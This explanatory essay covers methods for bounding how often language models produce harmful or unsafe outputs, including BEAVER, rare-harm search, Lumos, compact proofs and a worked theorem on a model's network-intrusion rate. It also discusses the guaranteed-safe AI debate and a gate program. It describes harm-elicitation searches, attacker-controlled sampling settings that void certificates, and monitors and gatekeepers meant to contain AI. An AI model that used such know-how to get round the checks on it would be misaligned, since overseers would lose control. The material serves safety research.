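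Conservative verifiers need less computation. Many go through the network layer by layer and compute, for each layer, a set that contains every value an altered input could produce there. If every output in the final set has the same label, the verifier issues a certificate. Otherwise it declines, even though the network may be robust.

A small example shows why such methods so often return no verdict. Suppose an input $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, two units each copy it, and a third unit subtracts one copy from the other, so the result is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit does not record that the copies are equal, so it computes a range of $-2$ to $2$. This range is correct but far too wide, and the verifier uses it as the starting point for the next layer.

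Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) judge in *Lumos* that verification from the weights does not scale to modern language models and loses too much precision. They add that earlier work on verifying networks mostly proved toy properties, such as robustness to swapping words from a fixed list. Existing verifiers also assume that a network gives one output for each input, but a language model draws each token at random and reads it back in before drawing the next.

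### Adding up a language model's responses

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, put that randomness to use. In one run, called a forward pass, a language model computes the probability of every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $s = t_1 t_2 \cdots t_n$ to a prompt is the product of these,

$$\mu(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_1 \cdots t_{i-1}),$$

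and the probabilities of all complete responses add up to 1. Nobody can list all the responses, but if some of those already found break a rule, their total probability is a certain lower bound on how often the model breaks it.

Let $P$ be the probability that a response obeys the rule, as judged by an oracle, which here means any program that always gives the same verdict on the same response. At every stage,

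$$\sum_{\text{found, obeys}} \mu(s) \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{found, breaks}} \mu(s).$$

BEAVER repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished response and extends it by every possible next token. In Wadhwa and colleagues' small example, a user asks a model for a command that lists files, and the oracle forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. The first forward pass gives the listing command "ls" a probability of 0.60 and the deletion command "rm" 0.12. After eight passes, BEAVER has found three acceptable commands with a total probability of 0.58 and one forbidden command with 0.09. The remaining 0.33 is undecided, so $P$ must lie between 0.58 and 0.91.

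Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one unfinished response per forward pass can resolve everything whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance in fewer passes. They tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. The three tasks were leaking email addresses from the Enron corpus (a public collection of company email), completing C and C++ code insecurely, and writing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts with adversarial instructions added. Verifying one prompt took about two minutes for the code and toxic text tasks.

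The responses were very short. For email addresses, with a limit of 16 tokens, the bounds were on average at most 0.043 apart for every model. For toxic text, with a limit of 32 tokens, the average gap ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4. More computation narrows the gap slowly, as the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B show:

| Tolerance | Code: average gap | Code: forward passes | Toxic text: average gap | Toxic text: forward passes |
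|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

In the code column, each tenfold cut in tolerance shrinks the gap by a little over a third and takes about five times as many forward passes. If this trend continued, narrowing the gap to 0.1%, the size of the developer's bound on intrusions, would take ten or eleven more tenfold cuts and about ten million times the computation.

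Proving that a model is unsafe is easier with BEAVER than proving that it is safe. Under many rules, nothing that follows a violation can undo it, so once a response breaks the rule, BEAVER can count all its continuations as violations at once. BEAVER has to follow a response that starts acceptably to its end, because it could still break the rule later.

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These chains were too long to enumerate, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 for each of ten prompts and ran BEAVER only on the short answer after each chain. On toxic prompts, 301 of the chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reached a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified that the probability of a toxic answer was above 10% for nine of these chains. It certified a probability of 10% or less for only one. Most cases stayed undecided because a refusal can be worded in so many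 ways that each wording has a probability below the tolerance.

The main experiments all call a model "safe" if it breaks the rule at most 10% of the time. At a 10% violation rate, an attacker who could resample the response would have a 90% chance of getting a violation within 22 attempts.

BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as a sampling method did, with fewer forward passes. However, the sampling method only added up the exact probabilities of the responses it found, and ignored how often violations occurred. An ordinary statistical test would have done much better. If the first three sampled responses all break the rule, a violation rate of 10% or less is implausible, because it would produce that result at most once in 1,000 times. Three responses take at most 96 forward passes, while BEAVER averaged about 450 to 600 on toxic text. If 3,000 sampled responses contained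 no violation, the rate would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence, which is far tighter than BEAVER's upper bounds. BEAVER's extra work does provide a bound without an error rate.

The theorem assumes the model's probabilities are exact, but Wadhwa and colleagues report that the probabilities they received varied slightly from run to run.

Response length is the main obstacle to using BEAVER on network intrusions. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each token in a response, the whole response has a probability of about 3% at 32 tokens, but about $10^{-46}$ at 1,000 tokens, which is far smaller than any realistic tolerance. BEAVER would also have to predict the output of the tools used in an intrusion attempt, and the oracle would need to determine whether the model had read the protected file.

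The task names also make the certified property sound closer to a capability than it is. For code, the oracle searches for patterns that usually indicate a security flaw, and the added instructions include requests to produce vulnerable code, so a high violation rate shows that a model complies with such requests, which is a propensity. For email, the oracle flags any of 3,294 listed addresses, and each prompt contains five addresses as examples. As described, the oracle would flag a model that copied a listed address from the prompt as well as one that had memorised the right address.

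### A lower bound on rare harm

A well-trained model may produce harmful responses so rarely that neither sampling nor a search through its most probable responses finds any. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful responses directly. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model, run both groups through the model under test, and take the average difference in activations as a direction associated with harm. They then extend the partial responses that score highest on a combination of probability and alignment with this direction, and add up the probabilities of the harmful responses they find.

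The lower bound is valid even if the direction is a poor guide, because the probabilities of any set of distinct harmful responses add up to at most the total probability of harm, however the researchers found them. A poor guide only makes the bound smaller.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the search gave a lower bound of $4 \times 10^{-7}$ on the probability of a harmful response. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses and gave only an upper bound of 5.2%. For a similar request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the search gave a lower bound of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, and sampling gave an upper bound of 26%, based on only 12 complete responses. The bounds for Phi-4 are sound but span 13 orders of magnitude. Each experiment covered several settings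 and took about an hour on one GPU.

A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every token a positive probability, so every text, including a working intrusion script, has a probability above zero. Only the size of a positive lower bound is therefore informative. At a probability of $4 \times 10^{-7}$, a user who kept asking would need about 2.4 million responses on average to get a harmful one. Someone with the weights could instead use Nazeri and colleagues' search to find a harmful response within 1,000 tokens, so the search is also an elicitation method.

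The oracle in several of these experiments is a list of forbidden words. It flags any response to a request about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi that names one of three software tools, including Scapy, a common Python package for handling network traffic. One flagged response begins by warning that hacking is illegal, then mentions Scapy. The bound on that output pattern is sound, but mentioning Scapy is no evidence that a model can hack anything.

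Nazeri and colleagues' search cannot certify a prompt as safe, because it produces no upper bound. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented it and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models, with a budget based on how many forward passes BEAVER used. BEAVER certified more prompts as risky in all four comparisons, by 47 to 20 in the most lopsided. But "risky" again meant a violation rate above 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for rates millions of times lower.

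### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

The bounds so far apply to one prompt at a time. To cover many prompts, researchers return to random sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task from a defined distribution, so they can compute an ordinary confidence interval from the number that BEAVER certified as risky. For each of the five models, at least 42% of the email prompts in the distribution are risky, at 95% confidence.

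The upper end of the interval does not limit the true share of risky prompts, because the interval counts prompts that BEAVER leaves undecided as not risky. On toxic text, BEAVER certified 54 of Qwen3-4B's 300 prompts as risky and 142 as safe, leaving 104 undecided. The interval runs from 14% to 23%, but up to 158 of the sampled prompts, or 53%, could be risky.

Lumos is a programming language for defining such distributions. A user describes the possible situations as a graph, and a Lumos program samples parts of it at random, turns them into prompts, and computes a confidence interval from the model's responses. The program defines the distribution, so a reader can check exactly which prompts the certificate covers. The certificate relies on the usual assumption that prompts in use come from the same distribution.

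Chaudhary and colleagues showed simulated driving scenes to two 7-billion-parameter models that accept images and asked whether a right turn was possible. The correct answer was always yes. With 200 samples per condition, the 95% interval for Qwen2-VL's accuracy was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. They describe the drop as a critical safety failure, but in the example they print, the model advises against the turn because visibility is poor, which they call overly cautious. The interval bounds how often the model answers "yes", so a cautious model could score 3% even if it correctly recognizes that the road is clear.

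Lumos can also call BEAVER on each sampled prompt and average the results. Chaudhary and colleagues did this with ten sets of 50 prompts to test whether models reveal email addresses. On average, the probability that the model kept the address private was between 52% and 76% for Qwen3-4B, and between 39% and 90% for Llama 3.2 3B. So, on average, Qwen3-4B reveals an address at least 24% of the time, and Llama at least 10%.

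Chaudhary and colleagues also sampled one response per prompt with each model's default settings. This gave an interval of 94% to 99% for both models, which does not overlap with the first result for Qwen3-4B. They explain that BEAVER covers everything the model could generate, while the samples reflect the default way of choosing tokens, which can make unlikely tokens rarer or exclude them. The weights and prompts are the same, so the difference comes from a setting that anyone running the model can change. A certificate for the default settings would therefore give little assurance against an attacker who controls them.

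### Proofs from an understanding of the model

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer a trained network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such an understanding to prove how well a model performs across an entire finite set of inputs without running it on all of them. The result about secret-string circuits does not rule this out, because the proof uses the model's weights, which a black-box tester cannot see.

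They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer and about 8,300 weights, and there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The models learned a simple algorithm based on attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to a transformer's output. The models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copy whatever they attend to.

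A proof has two parts. First, the researchers write a program $C$ that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and prove that this number never exceeds the true average score of any model with this architecture:

$$C(M) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[f(x, M(x))] \qquad \text{for every such model } M.$$

Here $f$ scores one answer, and $D$ is the distribution of inputs. Then $C$ runs on the model's weights. The simplest $C$ tries all 16.8 million inputs.

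A cheaper $C$ uses a fact about how attention combines tokens. Take the input 9, 40, 23, 17. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs that keep the largest number, 40, and the last, 17, and fill the other places with copies of at most one further number from the original, then it must be right on the original too. Checking the simpler inputs is enough, and there are far fewer of them. The cheapest proofs also use the algorithm itself, for example by treating all numbers well below the largest as interchangeable. The table gives the average accuracy that each approach could prove for the 151 models:

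| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only simpler inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the algorithm as well | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The bounds fall because $C$ must use a pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts of the model with whatever values would hurt the model's performance most.

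That pessimism is also the main obstacle to larger models. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried keeping only the main component of each matrix. The errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound was trivial. The same loss of precision occurred in the example of the two copied values, where the verifier did not account for how its parts fitted together. Gross and colleagues suspect that, in many networks, no short explanation exists for why small errors do not accumulate.

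Follow-up papers appeared in 2024 and 2025. One of them, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of how a model works, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. That may be a more realistic use for now than certifying a large model, because Gross and colleagues' models lack standard components of modern transformers, including the feed-forward layers that alternate with attention.

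This approach could in principle produce the kind of bound the developer wants. The theorem allows any score, so $f$ could be 1 when the model fails to break in and 0 when it succeeds. A proved average of at least 0.999 would then limit the success rate to 0.1% with no sampling error. The developer would first need a mathematical description of the simulated networks and tools, and an understanding of a model with many billions of weights.

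Such a bound would also still cover only one average under one elicitation method. A proved accuracy of 95.3% on 16.8 million inputs leaves room for about 790,000 wrong answers, and an attacker needs only one. The accuracy proofs establish the presence of a capability, in this case that the small models can find the largest number.

### Estimates of rare behaviour without a guarantee

Because sound bounds on rare events are so loose, some researchers estimate the probabilities instead, as in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and others. According to Nazeri and colleagues, both papers estimate the probability of harmful outputs on prompts sampled from datasets, and neither gives a theoretical guarantee that its estimates are accurate.

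Forecasts like those of Jones and others extrapolate from the tail of a sample. An evaluator might measure the probability of a harmful response on each of 1,000 prompts, fit a curve to the highest values, and extend the curve to predict the highest value among a million prompts. This works if the worst prompts in use are more extreme versions of the worst prompts in the sample.

A rare trigger like the old file servers would make such a forecast fail. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always unlocks the behaviour, the sample has a 99% chance of missing it, and fitting the curve more carefully would not help.

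Another approach is importance sampling, which Angell and others (2026) use with unsafe versions of language models, according to Nazeri and colleagues. The evaluator samples responses from the unsafe version, where harm is common, and weights each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A harmful response with a probability of $10^{-9}$ under the original and $10^{-2}$ under the unsafe version counts as $10^{-7}$ each time it occurs, and harmless responses count as zero. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harm, provided that the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the original can.

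An evaluator can turn that estimate into a sound lower bound on the true rate. By Markov's inequality, an average of non-negative values exceeds 20 times its expected value at most 5% of the time. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a lower bound with 95% confidence, even if the unsafe version never produces some kinds of harm. No similar argument gives an upper bound. If the unsafe version almost never produces the original model's most likely harmful response, the evaluator will probably not see it, and the estimate will be too low by an unknown amount.

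## Can a tested bound serve as a premise in a machine-checked proof?

None of the methods so far can prove a useful limit on how often a large model breaks into networks. A developer who wants a proof today would have to assume a limit based on test results, so the proof's value depends on exactly what the developer assumes and how well the tests support it.

### Where a test result enters the framework

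Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee made from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how well the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The AI acts on the world only through outputs the verifier has approved, so the AI can remain a black box.

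In the formal version, a policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and observations. A world model takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next:

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)).$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $O$ are the possible states, actions and observations, $\Delta$ denotes probability distributions over them, and $\mathcal{P}$ denotes sets of those distributions. A modeller who does not know which distribution is right can include all the candidates, and the guarantee must then hold for all of them. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$. The system qualifies if the result is in a range that someone has declared permissible.

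In the intrusion example, the simplest choice is to treat a whole attempt as one action. The state records how many attempts the AI model has made and whether it has read the protected file. For each new attempt, the world model returns every distribution in which the attempt succeeds with a probability between 0 and 0.001. The specification gives the worst-case probability that the file is still unread after 20 attempts, which might have to be at least 98%.

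This choice puts a fact about the AI into the description of its surroundings. A stricter use of the framework would treat each command the model types as an action and describe how the networks respond to it. The verifier would then have to determine from the model's weights whether the commands could ever together cause a break-in. This does not scale to models of this size, so the proof uses the tested bound instead.

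The substitution also raises the guarantee's level on the framework's scale of verifiers. The tests alone are at about Level 3 out of 10. If the same tests support an assumption in the world model, and a short proof derives the guarantee from that model, the verifier reaches Level 9 or even 10, because the scale grades it relative to the world model. The evidence is still the same 3,000 failures. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models separately, from 0 to 5. On that scale, Level 3 requires domain experts to audit the model fully, and Level 4 requires a proof that it is a sound simplification of physical law, which no test record can supply. Anyone told that a guarantee is at Level 9 should therefore also ask for the level of its world model.

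### The theorem

Written out, the developer's guarantee is short:

- **Premise 1.** Each attempt succeeds with probability at most 0.001.
- **Premise 2.** At most 20 attempts take place.
- **Conclusion.** The probability that any attempt succeeds is at most 2%.

Let $A_i$ be the event that attempt $i$ takes place and succeeds. Then

$$P(A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_{20}) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{20} P(A_i) \;\le\; 20 \times 0.001 = 0.02.$$

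As with the 10,000 attempts earlier, adding the probabilities doesn't require the attempts to be independent, and assuming independence would lower the bound only from 2% to 1.98%. If all 20 attempts always succeeded or failed together, the risk would be 0.1%. The 2% bound covers the worst case, in which no two attempts ever both succeed.

Independence matters when harm requires several things to go wrong at once. Dalrymple and colleagues mention fault trees, which safety engineers use to combine the failure rates of components. Suppose two monitors watch for break-ins and each misses one in 100. Together they miss one in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but one in 100 if they miss the same break-ins. A proof that multiplies the two rates needs independence as another premise, and testing each monitor separately does not establish it.

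The sum over 20 attempts also requires premise 1 to hold for the later attempts as well as the first. All 3,000 test attempts started from scratch. In use, a model might keep notes from its first attempt, such as a map of the network, and begin the second with an advantage. If the success rate rose steadily from 0.1% on the first attempt to 2% on the twentieth, the sum would be 21%. If the rate instead doubled with each attempt, the sum would pass 100% at the tenth, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

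The developer could wipe everything between attempts, so that each one starts as the tests did. It could also allow the learning and test for it. Suppose it had arranged its 3,000 attempts as 150 independent campaigns of 20, with the model keeping its notes within each campaign. If all 150 campaigns fail, the null-result formula limits the success rate of a campaign to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/150} \approx 1.98\%,$$

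at 95% confidence. This is the same 2% from the same number of attempts, and it no longer depends on any assumption about how the attempts within a campaign affect one another. For a developer who knows that the model will get 20 attempts, testing in campaigns of 20 is simply the better design.

The 20 attempts in premise 2 have to be a total. If 1,000 customers may each make 20, the sum covers 20,000 attempts and the bound is useless. The software around the model would have to enforce the limit, since the tests don't.

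### What if the premise is false?

The theorem gives a risk of 2% if premise 1 is true. Suppose somebody believes that it is true with a probability of 95%, and knows nothing about what happens otherwise. Then a break-in might be certain in the remaining 5% of cases, and the total risk is at most

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.069,$$

or about 7%. Most of this comes from the doubt about the premise, so a tighter premise held with the same confidence hardly helps. With a rate of one in a million in place of one in 1,000, the total is still just over 5%.

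Dalrymple and colleagues treat doubt about the world model in a similar way. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, then a property proved relative to the model should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ this is 98% over 20 steps but only 37% over 1,000, and an agent that works for hours can easily take 1,000 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues offer the formula as a very simple example and give no method for finding $\varepsilon$.

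The 95% in the 7% calculation cannot come directly from the test report, because a confidence level is not the probability that the premise is true. Among the models that pass, how often premise 1 is false also depends on which models people submit.

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 models, of which 900 have a success rate just above one in 1,000 and 100 can never succeed. About 5% of the 900, or 45, pass by luck, and all of the other 100 pass. Premise 1 is then false for 45 of the 145 models that passed, or 31%, and the same calculation can only bound the total risk at about 32%. If instead 900 models can never succeed and 100 have the higher rate, about five of those 100 pass, and premise 1 is false for five of the 905 models that passed, or 0.6%. The test is the same in both cases, so turning its confidence level into a probability that premise 1 is true requires a prior, which here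 is the mix of models the regulator receives.

The two numbers do agree under a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. After 3,000 failures, the probability that the rate is at most 0.1% is then 95%. But under this prior, an untested model's expected success rate is 50%, which is implausible for difficult intrusion tasks.

Under that prior, the chance of a success in the next 20 attempts is $20/3{,}021$, or 0.7%. The 7% figure is ten times higher because it counts a break-in as certain whenever the rate exceeds 0.1%, although after 3,000 failures any excess is probably slight. A bound and a confidence level leave out some of the information in the test results, and a proof that uses only those two numbers can't recover it. The total also depends on which confidence level is chosen. The same failures support a bound of about 0.15% at 99%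 confidence, which under this prior would give a total of about 4%.

### A guarantee about the procedure

A developer without a prior can still prove something by changing what the theorem is about. Consider the whole procedure: test a model 3,000 times, release it only if every attempt fails, and then allow 20 attempts in use. If the model's success rate is $p$, it passes with probability $(1-p)^{3{,}000}$. If each later attempt also succeeds with probability at most $p$, then

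$$P(\text{passes and then breaks in}) \;\le\; (1-p)^{3{,}000} \times 20p.$$

A capable model will almost certainly fail the test, and an incapable one will almost certainly not break in afterwards. Whatever the model's true break-in rate, the chance that it passes the test and then breaks in is at most 0.25%, which it reaches at a rate of about one in 3,000.

This theorem assumes that the test attempts were independent, that they all had the same success rate, and that the success rate in use is no higher. It does not assume that the rate is at most 0.1%. A proof checker could confirm every step that follows from these premises. If 10,000 models went through the procedure, the expected number that passed and then broke in would be at most about 25.

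The guarantee applies before the test, though, and a developer whose model has passed wants to know about that model. A model with a success rate of 1% would pass only about once in $10^{13}$ tests, but if it did, it would still have an 18% chance of breaking in within 20 attempts. Only a prior can rule out such a model after the test. The guarantee about the procedure may be enough for a regulator who sets rules for a whole industry, but probably not for whoever signs off a particular release.

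### What the premise has to record

"Each attempt succeeds with probability at most 0.001" leaves out almost everything that would make it true or false. A fuller version splits it in two. Let $p(M, e, D)$ be the success rate of model version $M$ under elicitation method $e$ on task distribution $D$, and let $p_i$ be the success rate of attempt $i$ in use. The developer assumes

$$p(M,e,D) \le u \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_i \le B\,p(M,e,D) \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,20,$$

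and concludes that the total risk is at most $20Bu$. The tests support $u = 0.001$. The factor $B$ is the assumption that links testing to deployment, and the original theorem silently set it to 1. With the factor of 50 from the file-server example, the bound is 100%.

To be sound, the premise has to fix at least the following:

| Condition | What to record | How the premise fails without it |
|---|---|---|
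| Model version | The exact weights and settings | The developer retrains the model and keeps the old bound |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, computing budget, any fine-tuning | An attacker uses a better method |
| Task distribution | The program that generated the test networks | Users point the model at easier networks |
| Trial count | Attempts, successes, error rate, stopping rule, discarded runs | The developer reports only the run that passed |
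| Dependence between trials | Which attempts share a template or a starting state | Near-copies of one task count as separate evidence |
| Link to deployment | The value of $B$ and the argument for it | Attempts in use succeed more often than attempts in testing |

The grading rule belongs in the record too.

An auditor can check most of these entries against logs, code and files. The link to deployment concerns attempts that have not happened yet, so the developer has to argue for it, and the argument has to hold against people who choose their own targets. For the elicitation entry, an auditor can use logs to confirm which method the developer used, but not that attackers lack a better one.

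Formal languages make some of these conditions harder to forget. If the premise names version 4 of a model, the proof checker will reject a proof about a system that runs version 5 until someone supplies a new premise. In Lean, the developer can also state the premise as a hypothesis, so that it appears in the theorem itself and not only in the list of axioms. The benefit is modest when the proof is one multiplication, but it would be larger for a system with hundreds of components, where nobody could keep track of every assumption by hand.

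### Does the proof only move the difficulty?

Critics of the guaranteed safe framework have made this objection in general terms. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model, a specification and a verifier do not solve the problem of safety, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't. He still wants formal verification in a portfolio of methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it.

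Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates the point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, removing every software fault would only reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

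Dickson expects the gap to be wider for the threats that worry people most, because models of them would have to include human bodies and minds. Dalrymple and colleagues want to address dangerous DNA, for example, and to prove a sequence harmless, a machine would need to predict its effects on a person. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating it would also require accurate data about their starting state. He concludes that proofs about AI in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods.

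Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that a guarantee is about a model of the world and that no model is perfect. But an imprecise model can still be right. If it states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, nobody needs to predict the exact temperature or measure every starting condition. A model is a sound overapproximation if it allows for everything that could really happen, along with some things that couldn't. Whatever someone proves about such a model also holds in reality.

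Ammann applies this to viruses. She argues that one can show a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body, by checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and establishing that no pair lets the virus in. Because the test errs on the safe side, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It replaces an impossible calculation with a very hard one, but it adds premises, such as that the list of surface proteins is complete.

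Dickson also says the framework's supporters believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe objects that this misdescribes the proposal, because a specification can itself include probabilities of harm. The framework's text supports him, since it explicitly accepts an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The intrusion theorem, with its 2% bound, is a guarantee of this kind. Ammann answers the objection about short periods by saying that a short guarantee can be enough if a simpler backup controller is ready to take over. The verifier then has to show only that the system will stay, over the next couple of steps, in a state from which the backup could recover it.

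Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework and an earlier paper with Max Tegmark that the critics also discuss, takes a stricter position. He thinks a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find whatever weaknesses it has. He wants a gatekeeper between the AI and the world that allows an action only if the AI supplies a proof that the action meets the specification. This would not involve verifying the weights of large neural networks, which he agrees is impractical. For DNA, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the gatekeeper would ensure that the machine makes only those, without predicting what a sequence does to a body.

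The approved list meets much of Dickson's objection to the DNA example, but it supports a narrower claim. The board's judgement about each sequence is still a premise, though biologists can examine it case by case. The framework includes both the narrower and the broader claim. Dalrymple and colleagues describe DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is close to Omohundro's list. They also imagine an agent that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound, and Dickson's doubts apply fully to that version.

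Researchers and commenters still dispute how often a model can be both sound and informative. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would need. Ammann had already conceded that the approach is unsuited to chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She considers it better suited to well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. Another commenter on the same post called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible, and added that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The claim about monitoring is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor can detect that it is wrong.

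The same dispute applies to the intrusion theorem. Its premise is already an overapproximation, since it allows any success rate from 0 to 0.1%. A developer who is unsure of that limit can raise it, but a limit of 1% raises the bound on total risk to 20%, and a limit of 5% raises it to 100%, where the theorem is still true but rules nothing out. So for the proof to be useful, the developer has to know that the true rate in use is well below 5%. Better scaffolding can raise a score by far more than 5 percentage points, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo, so a cautious developer could not be sure from a null result alone that the rate is at most 5%.

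Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right about this theorem. The proof is one line long, and all the difficulty of the guarantee is in premise 1. His alternative does not avoid that difficulty, since a threat modeller who concludes that the model is harmless relies on the same premise. Ammann and her co-authors themselves say that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and they write theirs down. Writing down its own assumptions showed the developer that it had tacitly assumed $B = 1$ and neglected learning between attempts. The developer could have discovered both without a proof checker, by carefully stating what the proof would assume.

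### How ARIA changed course

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to build systems of this kind. Its budget is about £60 million, according to *Nora Ammann*, a profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. Dalrymple was its first director. The programme's original aims, set out in a thesis from early 2024, were to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

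Part of the plan was to fund a team to develop machine learning systems for this kind of work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. The last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and he now thought many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that he would select nobody.

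According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical advisor. Her new thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million ARIA had set aside for machine learning into tools for writing and checking formal models. It also gives up much of the political aim because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will instead concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The work runs until the end of 2027.

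The tools are for AI agents that write specifications, programs and proofs on a scale no human team could match. One planned component is a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, so that everything in it is true as long as the proof checker and its axioms are sound. Such a database would accept the intrusion theorem with premise 1 as a hypothesis, whether or not the model can break into networks. Ammann recognises the general problem. She writes that as proving becomes easier, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people need to audit these with care. Part of the programme therefore aims to help them do this, for example with tools that search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

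This is close to what the critics had argued. Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs but much less with modelling and specification, where he saw the greatest challenges. Ammann expected AI assistants to help with modelling too, for instance by suggesting parts of a model or generating surprising consequences of a draft. Both now think the remaining difficulty lies in the premises, but they disagree about how much AI can help with it.

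The premises are easier to defend in cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which formally verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A proof about a firewall describes software that engineers wrote in order to verify it. The proof needs no premise about how good the attacker is at finding bugs, provided that the attack comes through a channel included in the formal model. For the developer with 3,000 failures, this would guarantee something about the networks under attack, and the guarantee would hold even against AI models that nobody had tested.

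## Can a running system be held to the conditions under which it was tested?

The intrusion theorem applies to one version of one model, using the tools and computing budget it had in the tests and making at most 20 attempts. Software around the model can enforce some of these conditions, so the developer no longer has to assume they hold. The software can only monitor others, such as whether the networks in use still resemble the test networks.

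### A gate in front of the model

Suppose the developer puts a small program, a gate, between the model and its users. The gate goes through these steps for every attempt:

```
if hash(weights, settings, tools, prompt template) != tested_hash: refuse
if attempts_used >= 20: refuse
attempts_used = attempts_used + 1
erase whatever the model kept from earlier attempts
run the attempt, and stop it at the tested token limit
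```

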